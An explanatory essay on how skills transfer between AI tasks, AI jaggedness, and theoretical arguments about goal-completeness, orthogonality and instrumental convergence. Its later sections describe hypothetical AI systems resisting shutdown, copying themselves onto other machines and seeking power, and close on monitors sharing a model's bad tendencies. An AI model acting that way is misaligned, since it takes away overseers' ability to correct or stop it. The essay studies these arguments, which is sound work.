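Training an AI model in one subject often improves it in others, but the size of the effect varies greatly, and sometimes the model gets worse. To measure this transfer, researchers have to change the training and keep everything else the same, because they can't detect it from correlated scores. For example, they can take two copies of a model, train one on task A and test both on task B. If the trained copy scores 46% on B and the other scores 40%, the transfer from A to B is +6 points. If the trained copy scores 35% instead, the transfer is −5 points, which is called negative transfer.

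### From text to pictures

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Kevin Lu and colleagues tested how far training on text would carry over to other kinds of data. They froze almost all the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and trained only the input and output layers and a few small adjustments in between, about 0.1% of the total. On a test of recognising objects in small photographs, this network scored 72%, while one with frozen random weights scored 62%. Random networks can be universal too, so the extra ten points came from GPT-2's training on text rather than from universality.

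Lu and colleagues also concluded that freezing the network worked about as well as training all of it. Later that year, Danielle Rothermel and colleagues showed in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* that this result depended on a poorly chosen learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With better rates, networks that started from GPT-2's weights did at least as well as new ones on every task, but only if training could change all the weights. So learning from text helps with pictures, mainly by giving further training a better starting point.

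### Training on maths alone

Maths suits such experiments because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems in two ways. One copy learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model. The other learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and training makes those with the right final answer more likely. The table gives some of the scores in per cent.

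| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising made-up answers | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

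Reinforcement learning on maths raised scores on every test in the table, while imitation raised some and sharply lowered others. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 publicly available models, although those models also differed in other ways.

Some of these changes have little to do with reasoning. The last test asks for a yes or no, so guessing would get about half the answers right. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read. The planning score of 10.7% before training is also suspiciously low, probably for the same reason. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same untrained model on the same planning benchmark with their own procedure, and it scored 54.3%. After reinforcement learning on maths it scored 66.1%, close to Huan and colleagues' figure.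 The gain was 12 points in one study and 55 in the other, mostly because the scores before maths training were so different.

The transferability index, a summary figure that Huan and colleagues propose, is unreliable whenever a starting score is close to zero. It divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in maths, and multiplies by 100. In a second imitation experiment, in which the larger model wrote its solutions without a long chain of thought, the average relative gain was 18% in maths and 134% on four other reasoning tests. This gives an index of about 740, compared with 80 for reinforcement learning. But nearly all of the 134% comes from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. The model got worse on two of the other three tests.

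Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on Huan and colleagues' maths problems. They also trained another copy of Qwen on these problems plus 5,000 programming problems. The table shows each model's change, in percentage points, after this training.

| Test | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Gemma, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | +18.8 | +31.9 | +2.5 |
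| Programming contests | +2.6 | +9.2 | −3.4 |
| Graduate-level science | +4.9 | +7.3 | −2.2 |
| Planning | +11.8 | +17.8 | −4.3 |
| Using tools | −8.2 | −10.3 | +9.3 |
| Following instructions | −6.6 | −9.5 | −1.2 |

The same training moved the two models in opposite directions on four of these six tests. One likely reason is that Gemma had already been trained as an assistant and had less left to learn. It gained only 2.5 points in competition maths, so there was little new skill to carry over. Qwen's results also differ from those of Huan and colleagues, whose version got slightly better at following instructions.

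Cheng and colleagues found that training Qwen on programming and maths problems, rather than maths problems alone, improved its results on all four maths tests they used. That looks like positive transfer from code to maths. But adding the programming problems also made Qwen worse at using tools and following instructions.

### Knowledge or habits?

A model might do better at science after training on maths because it has learned something both subjects need, or because it has picked up a useful habit, such as working through a problem at length. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of teaching maths to models. After training on short maths solutions and ordinary conversations, Mistral-7B's score on simple word problems rose from 40.7% to 72.4%. But it did worse on six of eight general reasoning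 tests than a copy trained on conversations alone.

Training on long solutions, in which the writer checks and corrects the work, had a very different effect. LIMO, a larger model, was trained on only 817 maths problems with such solutions. In relative terms, its score rose by 10.2% on graduate-level science questions and by 11.8% on a logic test. It also wrote longer answers in other subjects. Since so few maths problems can't have taught it much chemistry, it was probably making better use of knowledge from its earlier training.

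Cheng and colleagues describe this process with a simplified mathematical model. They treat each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. If there are two strategies and one training problem, the odds of choosing the first strategy on a new problem become

new odds = old odds × r^c

where r is the factor by which training changed the odds on the training problem, and c measures how similar the two problems look to the network. Suppose a model is equally likely to reason step by step or to answer at once, and training on maths raises the odds of step-by-step reasoning from 1:1 to 9:1. For a new problem with c = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 9^0.5 = 3, so the model now reasons step by step 75% of the time. If only that strategy works on the new problem, its chance of using a working strategy has risen from 50% to 75%. If only a direct answer works, the chance has fallen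 to 25%. The same change in habits can produce positive transfer to one task and negative transfer to another.

The model's answers provide some support for this account. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after Qwen's training on maths. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers to the same question. These strategies may be new to the model, or they may have been too rare before training to appear in 16 answers.

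Tests with repeated attempts show a similar pattern. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, training raised the score on a single attempt from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 27 problems at least once and the trained model solved 25. On this test, training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the untrained model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

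### Does code teach a model to reason?

Many developers believe that training on computer code improves reasoning in general. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, in this case about 10 trillion tokens. The researchers trained models from scratch with and without standalone programs, and kept texts that mix code with explanations in both cases.

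The models trained on standalone programs were much better at programming but scored 14.38% lower on maths. The drop was largest on hard problems and almost absent on simple word problems. In a second comparison, adding maths texts raised scores on one set of programming contest problems by 37.11% but lowered them by 17.30% on a test of predicting what a program will do.

These figures don't show that code interferes with learning maths. Zhao and colleagues kept the total amount of text constant, so when they removed the programs, they added more of everything else, including maths. The extra maths text may explain the improvement in maths. This comparison is the relevant one for a developer with a fixed budget, but it combines the effect of learning code with the effect of learning less of other things.

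The kind of code also matters. Zhao and colleagues think that earlier studies found a benefit from code because they counted web pages and mixtures of code and explanation as code. Replacing some maths texts with others that set out their steps in a clear structure raised maths scores by 17.56% and barely changed programming scores. So worked reasoning may be what helps, whatever subject it comes from.

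*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) is more favourable to code. It compares 14 models in four conditions: no further training, training on code, training on ordinary language, and training on both. One of the two conditions that included code did best on 64% of language tasks and 86% of maths and code-understanding tasks. But if the three kinds of training were equally good and all better than none, a condition that included code would do best two thirds of the time by chance. So the 64% is no evidence that code helps with language, but the 86% is some evidence that it helps with maths.

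Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes small models that learned to pick the best of several proposed solutions. Training on maths solutions also helped them choose between programs, but training on programs helped little with maths. In *ROSS* (2026), further training on maths improved a larger Qwen model on every code and instruction-following test, while further training on code lowered one maths score by 1.77 points and raised two others by 1.61 and 2.70.

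Transfer also depends on the target task. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small Qwen model got better at maths after reinforcement learning in any of four subjects, but got better at logic and puzzles mostly after training on those tasks. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning brings out skills learned in pretraining, since pretraining data contains far more maths than logic puzzles.

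Some apparent transfer comes from a teacher model. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), small models improved at maths after training only on questions about code or science, or on requests to follow instructions. But a stronger model that was good at maths was correcting their answers token by token. The choice of teacher affected the results more than the subject of the questions did, so the small models seem to have learned from the teacher and not from the task.

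Failure to find transfer can also be misleading. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30% of the pretraining text, and only 14 of 27 tasks responded detectably to material about the task itself. Finding no transfer on the other 13 is weak evidence that there was none, because the tests didn't detect even the effect of direct teaching.

### Hacking without lessons in hacking

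In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

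The comparison between 90.5% and 81% is close to a controlled experiment. The removed material helped, since without it the model failed on twice as many tasks (19% instead of 9.5%). But the released model kept 48 of the 57 points that the uncut version gained over K3. Moonshot left general coding in the training, as Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as repairing it, so transfer from ordinary programming is the most natural explanation for the skill that remained.

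However, the 48 points don't measure that transfer. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. It may therefore have inherited knowledge of hacking from K3, which was already fairly capable. In government tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The filter may also have missed some material. To measure the transfer properly, Moonshot would have to train a model from scratch without anything about hacking.

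### Designing proteins with a language model

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists normally use specialised models to design proteins. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature.

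This shows that a model trained for many purposes can do useful work in a field that had its own specialised systems, but not that skill at other tasks produced the ability. GPT-6's training probably included a lot of biology, and OpenAI didn't report a version trained without it. Specialised models also helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. Comparing results with and without those models would show how much GPT-6 contributed, but finding out where its ability came from would require changing its training.

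### How uneven are current systems?

Researchers use the word jaggedness for large differences in a system's ability between tasks that people find similarly hard. If skills always carried over, a system that was excellent at one task would instead be at least decent at most others. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide the result by the standard deviation among people. They cap extreme values, for instance at 3 and −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the resulting numbers across tasks.

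In their two-task example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition maths and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, so the index fell to 0.91. The newer model was better at both tasks, but it improved much more on visual puzzles, where the older one was weak.

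Part of this fall reflects the limits of the tests. The maximum score on the maths competition is 15, which is 2.50 standard deviations above the average, so a model near the top has almost no room to improve. Two perfect scores would give an index of 0.47. The index would then fall even if the model's real advantage in maths kept growing.

Reading a clock with hands is a well-known example of AI's uneven skill across tasks. On ClockBench, a test published in September 2025, people read 89% of the clocks correctly, while the best model read 13%. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best model at about 50%, although AI had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

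Other weaknesses have shrunk just as quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

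The Remote Labor Index covers much broader work. It measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. AI still failed on most projects, but scores are rising fast enough that a list of things it can't do soon becomes outdated.

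### Where do the gaps come from?

A model may do badly at a task because it has seen too few examples. Most photographs of clocks come from advertisements, which usually show ten past ten. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time on Analog Clocks?* (2025), Tairan Fu and colleagues tested this explanation by training GPT-4.1 on extra pictures of clocks. The model became much better at reading ordinary clocks, but it had trouble with distorted dials and unusual hands, so it had not gained a general understanding of clocks.

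Perception also seems to be part of the problem. On ClockBench, models that read the time correctly could usually answer questions about it, such as what the time would be some hours later. So their difficulty was seeing where the hands pointed, and being good at arithmetic doesn't help with that.

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which helps explain why maths and programming improved so fast. The quality of the check also matters. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, models gained more from training on maths than on code, and a likely reason is that a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests and be rewarded as if it were correct. The quality of a film script or a garden plan is even harder to check automatically.

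A model may also have the necessary skill but lack suitable tools or memory. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence of this, because the same model scored almost 30 points higher with a different setup and no further training. But no setup had brought the models of March 2026 anywhere near this level, so better training must account for much of the rise since then.

It is hard to tell whether that training was specific to the task. ARC-AGI-3 has public practice games, and companies don't publish everything they train on. The Remote Labor Index covers so many kinds of work that preparing for each project separately would be impractical, so gains on it suggest broader progress. But a company can also get broad improvement by training on many tasks. Maier reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's reinforcement learning covered hundreds of task domains. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists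 coding, 3D modelling and financial research as the main advances, which looks more like a list of priorities than the even improvement a single ability would produce. Researchers could find out whether skill carries over by leaving some domains out of the training and testing the model on them, much as Moonshot did with hacking.

### General models against specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to win because they don't use resources on unrelated tasks. Where people have tested both, the specialist has often lost to a newer general model. The financial data company Bloomberg trained a language model, BloombergGPT, on about half financial text. Xianzhi Li and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, found that GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on most of the tasks they compared. On questions that required calculations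 with company figures, GPT-4 scored 76% and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names. GPT-4 was almost certainly trained with far more computing power, so the comparison shows that scale can outweigh specialisation but doesn't rule out that specialisation helps.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) makes a closer comparison. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI gave its o1 model extra training in programming and designed a procedure for choosing which of its many programs to submit. This system scored 213 points, about the same as the median contestant. The later o3 model scored 396 on the same problems, enough for a gold medal, without a procedure designed for the contest. It had learned to check its faster programs by writing simple, slow ones, which replaced some of the work people had done by hand. But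 o3 was a generation newer. It had also been trained extensively on programming, so it was general only in that its training covered other subjects too.

Chess shows the opposite result. At a tournament for language models in August 2025, o3 won every match, and Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. The best chess programs are rated above 3,500. They calculate millions of positions a second, which a language model can't do by writing out its reasoning. A language model that can use a computer can also run a chess program, just as GPT-6 used specialised models for its proteins.

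For a buyer, the answer also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a general model handles 95% of letters and 55% of charts correctly, while a specialist handles 40% of letters and 80% of charts. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, the general model scores 75% and the specialist 60%. In an office where four fifths of the work is charts, the general model scores 63% and the specialist 72%. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that developers should therefore publish scores for each category of task, so that buyers can weight them by their own work. The more evenly a general model performs across tasks, the less this weighting matters and the harder it is to justify the cost of building a specialist.

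## Does general capability make tasks or goals alike?

Two tasks can run on the same computer and have nothing else in common, and two equally capable AI systems can pursue opposite goals, so universality gives us no reason to expect tasks or goals to converge. We have other reasons to expect some convergence. Solving certain problems also solves others, and an AI with almost any goal may find it useful to stay switched on and gather resources. But these reasons depend on the particular problems and on the AI's surroundings.

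### Simulation and reduction

A universal machine simulates each of its programs separately, which is why improving the flight simulator did nothing for the spreadsheet.

A reduction connects two problems much more closely. It translates every case of problem A into a case of problem B whose answer also gives the answer to the original case. With this translation, a method for solving B can also be used to solve A.

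Two well-known problems show how this works. In the satisfiability problem, we have a list of conditions about statements that can be true or false, and we want to know if all the conditions can hold at once. In the party problem, which computer scientists call "independent set", we know which people quarrel and want to invite a certain number of guests who all get on. Suppose the conditions are "A or B", "not A, or B" and "not B, or C". We create one imaginary guest for each way of meeting each condition:

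| Condition | Guests |
|---|---|
| A or B | A1, B1 |
| not A, or B | not-A2, B2 |
| not B, or C | not-B3, C3 |

Two guests quarrel if they come from the same row or contradict each other, as A1 and not-A2 do. We look for three guests who get on. They must come from different rows, and their statements don't contradict each other, so we can make all three true, which meets every condition. For example, B1, B2 and C3 get on, so making B and C true solves the original problem. Conversely, any solution to the conditions makes at least one guest's statement true in each row, and inviting one such guest per row gives a party without quarrels.

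Both problems are NP-complete, as is Blum and Rivest's problem of fitting a small network to examples. Every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly reduces to each of them, so a fast, exact method for one would give fast, exact methods for all the others.

However, being fairly good at one problem may not help with another, even when a reduction connects them. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and the largest possible party in which no two guests quarrel has 500 guests. Finding that party is the same as finding the smallest group to leave out, which also has 500 people. A simple method for the second problem repeatedly picks two people who quarrel and leaves out both. The method is fairly good, since it never leaves out more than twice as many people as necessary. But here it might leave out all 1,000, so the party would have no guests. This matters for AI because most of its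 skills are imperfect.

### Is there a task that contains all the others?

AI researchers call a task AI-complete if solving it would give us a general AI. *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* traces the term to Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s and mentions the Turing test as a classic candidate. The name alludes to NP-completeness, but nobody has worked out the exact translations between tasks that would justify the comparison.

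Text prediction is another candidate. *10 quick takes about AGI* gives the example of a transcript of a game between two copies of the chess program Stockfish. A system that always predicted the next move correctly could play as well as Stockfish, so chess reduces to perfect text prediction. The post also gives the example of a hash followed by the text that produced it. A hash is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text but extremely hard to reverse, so perfect prediction would include tasks that no practical system can do.

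Real language models predict imperfectly, so the reduction doesn't guarantee anything about them. Suppose one token in a million is a chess move, and expert knowledge would reduce the uncertainty about each move by three bits. That knowledge would improve the model's average prediction by only 0.000003 bits per token. A model can therefore predict text very well overall and still play chess like a casual player, as o3 did.

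The translation also has to be easier than the task. Otherwise every task would reduce to adding 1 and 1, because the translation could solve the task itself and leave only that sum to do. Nobody knows an easy translation between diagnosing an illness and designing a bridge, for example. Skill at one may still help with the other, but only through transfer.

### Goal-completeness

In *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, Liron Shapira considers one very general kind of task, bringing about a chosen outcome. He calls an AI goal-complete if it takes any goal as input and produces actions that effectively steer the future towards it. Such an AI could pursue the goal of any narrower AI, just as a universal machine can run the program of any other machine. Developers also keep increasing the range of goals that AI can accept and its success in achieving them, so Shapira expects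 AI to converge on goal-complete systems, much as devices converged on general-purpose chips.

Shapira thought GPT-4 had gone furthest in both respects, because people can describe an enormous range of goals in ordinary language. He also thinks natural selection made the human brain goal-complete.

One reader commented that the no-free-lunch theorem makes the concept meaningless. The reader argued that most possible goals specify the position of every atom in the universe, and that random action does as well as a superintelligence when averaged over all possible goals. Shapira found this pedantic. He replied that most Turing machines produce enormous, nearly random strings that no real computer could print, and that we don't consider this a flaw in computers.

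A better reply is that the theorem doesn't apply here. It is about a searcher who has to discover the goal by trying things out, whereas a goal-complete AI receives the goal as input. Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and four buttons, each leading to a different outcome, and the goal is one of the eight outcomes, chosen at random. An agent that knows what the buttons do succeeds half the time, whenever one of them leads to the goal. An agent that presses one at random succeeds one time in eight. If the goals specified every atom, both agents would nearly always fail, but the one that knows what the buttons do would still succeed more often.

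The reader's other objection is harder to answer. An AI that acts at random forever will eventually reach almost any goal, so the important word in Shapira's definition must be "effectively". Shapira agreed that very slow or weak steering is a degenerate case. He compared it to a Turing machine that prints every possible output, and asked whether that would count as universal. It wouldn't, because it never indicates which output is the answer. But a machine can be universal however slow it is, as Turing noted, while an AI that takes a trillion years to make a cup of tea is not goal-complete in any useful sense.

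Shapira calls humans goal-complete because many of the smarter ones can make plans that do much better than chance for a very broad range of goals. He also said that the term means what most people call AGI. His claim that such an AI could pursue any narrower AI's goal therefore assumes broad competence rather than deriving it, and his forecast amounts to a prediction that developers will build AGI. He may well be right about that, but the evidence has to come from progress in AI, not from the comparison with Turing's machine.

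### Any goal or one particular goal

A system that accepts any goal has no particular goal built into its design. If AI developers converge on such systems, the systems could do completely different things, depending on who instructs them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued more generally that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and by a final goal he meant something an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent AI's only final goal might therefore be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

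Bostrom accepts that there may be moral facts, and that anybody who fully understood them would want to act on them. But a system might still plan superbly and lack whatever it takes to understand them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. We might call this man irrational, but he could still be very good at planning around his preference, for example by moving all his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

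Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, which excludes goals that are too complex to store and goals about the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid. His best argument involves an "oracle", an AI that accurately predicts the results of possible actions. A simpler AI with some goal G could use the oracle to predict the result of each of its options, then choose the one that served G best. Together they would form a highly intelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who thinks that all superintelligent AI must share certain goals therefore has to explain why nobody could build an oracle, or why it would only help with those goals. The reply that every good predictor will have goals of its own, and may deliberately give false predictions to defeat ours, is a strong claim with little evidence behind it.

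Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how people use the orthogonality thesis in warnings about AI. They argue that the claim that AI will become superintelligent relies on general intelligence, which would include the ability to think about one's goals, while the thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence. They are right that an argument needs to use "intelligence" in one sense throughout. But an AI could think about its goal and keep it, since it would have to judge the goal by some standard, and its existing goals might supply that standard. An AI that never questioned its goal could also beat us at strategy and engineering. Müller and Cannon accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage.

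Other critics appeal to evidence about actual minds. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence can't be separated from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports that general models have the common sense to avoid the best-known imagined disaster, in which an AI turns everything into paperclips. This evidence is about which minds are likely, but the orthogonality thesis is about which are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the claim about possibility and then drawing conclusions about likelihood. The criticism is fair, because showing that a sand-counting AI is possible doesn't show how often training would produce one. Models that learn from human writing might well end up with similar and fairly human values. That kind of goal convergence would come from the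 training data, and different data could lead to different values.

In the podcast where he dismissed general intelligence, Yann LeCun said, according to The Decoder, "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate." This applies the orthogonality thesis to one goal, domination, although LeCun was arguing against people who share Bostrom's worries. He is right that ambition doesn't follow from intelligence, but the main argument that AI will seek power doesn't assume ambition.

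### Useful for almost any goal

An AI might seek power because power helps it achieve another goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless someone counteracts these tendencies. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. If the robot understood that it would win no more games once switched off, it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It would also have a reason to copy itself onto other machines. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. His list of widely useful aims also includes better technology, better thinking and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

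Omohundro went further and predicted that almost all powerful AI systems would converge on one architecture, with an explicit measure of what they value and consistent choices based on it. He argued this from the wastefulness of inconsistency, not from universality. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep buying tickets and never be satisfied. He expected an AI that could modify itself to remove such flaws. Bostrom expects less pressure towards consistency, because removing every flaw takes effort and an agent may never meet anyone who exploits the ones that remain.

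Instrumental convergence depends on what an agent can do and what its environment rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that in Atari games, staying alive helps both an agent trying to finish the game and one that is merely curious. An ordinary chess program runs on a universal computer but doesn't resist being switched off, because it can only choose between chess moves. A controller too simple to be universal might learn to block its off switch if it could reach the switch and was rewarded for every minute it ran.

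### A theorem about power

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) makes part of this argument exact. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room, where it chooses one of three states to stay in forever. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to shutdown and the three states in the room. In 18 of them, or 75%, the highest reward is in the room, so if we ignore any reward along the way, the agent does best by not shutting down.

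Turner and colleagues define the power of a position s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the immediate reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the total reward from s onwards if the agent follows the best plan. The weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before is γ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the average covers the possible arrangements of rewards. In the example, the formula gives the average of the best final reward within reach, which is 3.75 for the room and 2.5 for shutting down. Suppose one position offers every option that another does, and perhaps more, once the states are suitably relabelled. Turner and colleagues proved that at least as many arrangements of rewards then make the first position more powerful than the second as make it less powerful. They also proved that, under similar conditions, the action that keeps more options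 open tends to be the best one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorems but doubts that they tell us much about real AI. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, the highest reward is in Dreamland for 75% of the arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should now choose Dreamland. Either we can make AI safe this easily, or a sensible agent would see that the nine states are practically the same. The second is more plausible, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will choose.

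Thorstad also argues that we can't treat an agent's values as random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a street crossing than to help her, but a well-brought-up person still isn't likely to rob her. Agents also don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI could find power useful but refuse to harm people to get it.

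This seems right, but much then depends on training, and some of Thorstad's evidence about training is weak. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer in such a conversation is a poor guide to what a much more capable system would do if it could act on its own.

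Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proved more generally that if one option offers everything another does and more, an agent that maximises expected value and whose final goals are unknown is more likely to choose it. He measures power by the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and the range of probabilities it can give them. But he also proved that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of such agents. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, which leaves each of the others at about 8%. The table shows the chance of a satisfactory result for two kinds of agent.

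| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with any outcome but one | 100% | 92% |
| Satisfied with only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

The first agent gains more by ruling out an outcome, while the second gains more by favouring one, so we can't predict which an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. It is much less useful if the AI has strong rivals and seeking power requires large sacrifices. An AI's architecture doesn't determine which of these situations it will be in.

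### Services instead of an agent

These arguments mostly concern agents that pursue goals over a long time. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI doesn't have to take that form. He expected developers to automate AI research step by step and use it to produce a growing collection of services, such as translating documents, designing circuits and testing those designs. Each service would have a bounded task and limited resources. The collection would be general because it could develop a new service for any new task.

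Automated AI development is the closest thing to a reduction between cognitive tasks. If a system can turn the description of a task into a trained AI that does it, then skill at developing AI covers every task that AI can learn. But each new AI may still need its own data, tests and computing.

In Drexler's model, a system can also have general ability without having broad goals. A translation service may need to know a lot about the world, but resisting shutdown would not help it finish the page. But a modest goal isn't enough to make a system safe. Bostrom pointed out that an AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count if it faced no penalty for further checks. A service therefore needs limits on its time and resources as well as a limited task.

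The usual reply is that a unified agent would outperform a collection of services. Gwern Branwen argued in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents don't have to wait for people and can learn faster by choosing their own data and experiments. Shapira expects the same of goal-complete AI. An AI working alone at two seconds per step would finish a 500-step job in about 17 minutes. If a person spent a minute approving each step, the job would take more than eight hours, and few companies would accept that delay for long.

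But Drexler's services don't need approval at every step. A person who checks only the plan and the result might add half an hour. The agent's advantage would be small for translating a manual and greatest in work such as running a company, where each decision depends on the last and nobody can describe the whole task in advance. Developers can also combine the two approaches, as OpenAI did when its general model used specialised ones to design proteins.

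The computer engineer who debated Shapira preferred bounded systems for safety and described a self-driving car project in which a simple microcontroller could take control from the AI under certain conditions. The engineer thought designers could guard against an AI that tried to betray people, as long as other AI systems didn't help it. This condition might be hard to meet if a company made all its services from one general model. The services would have separate tasks, but they and the systems that monitored them could share any bad tendency that the original training had left in the weights. Independently trained monitors would reduce this risk but cost more.
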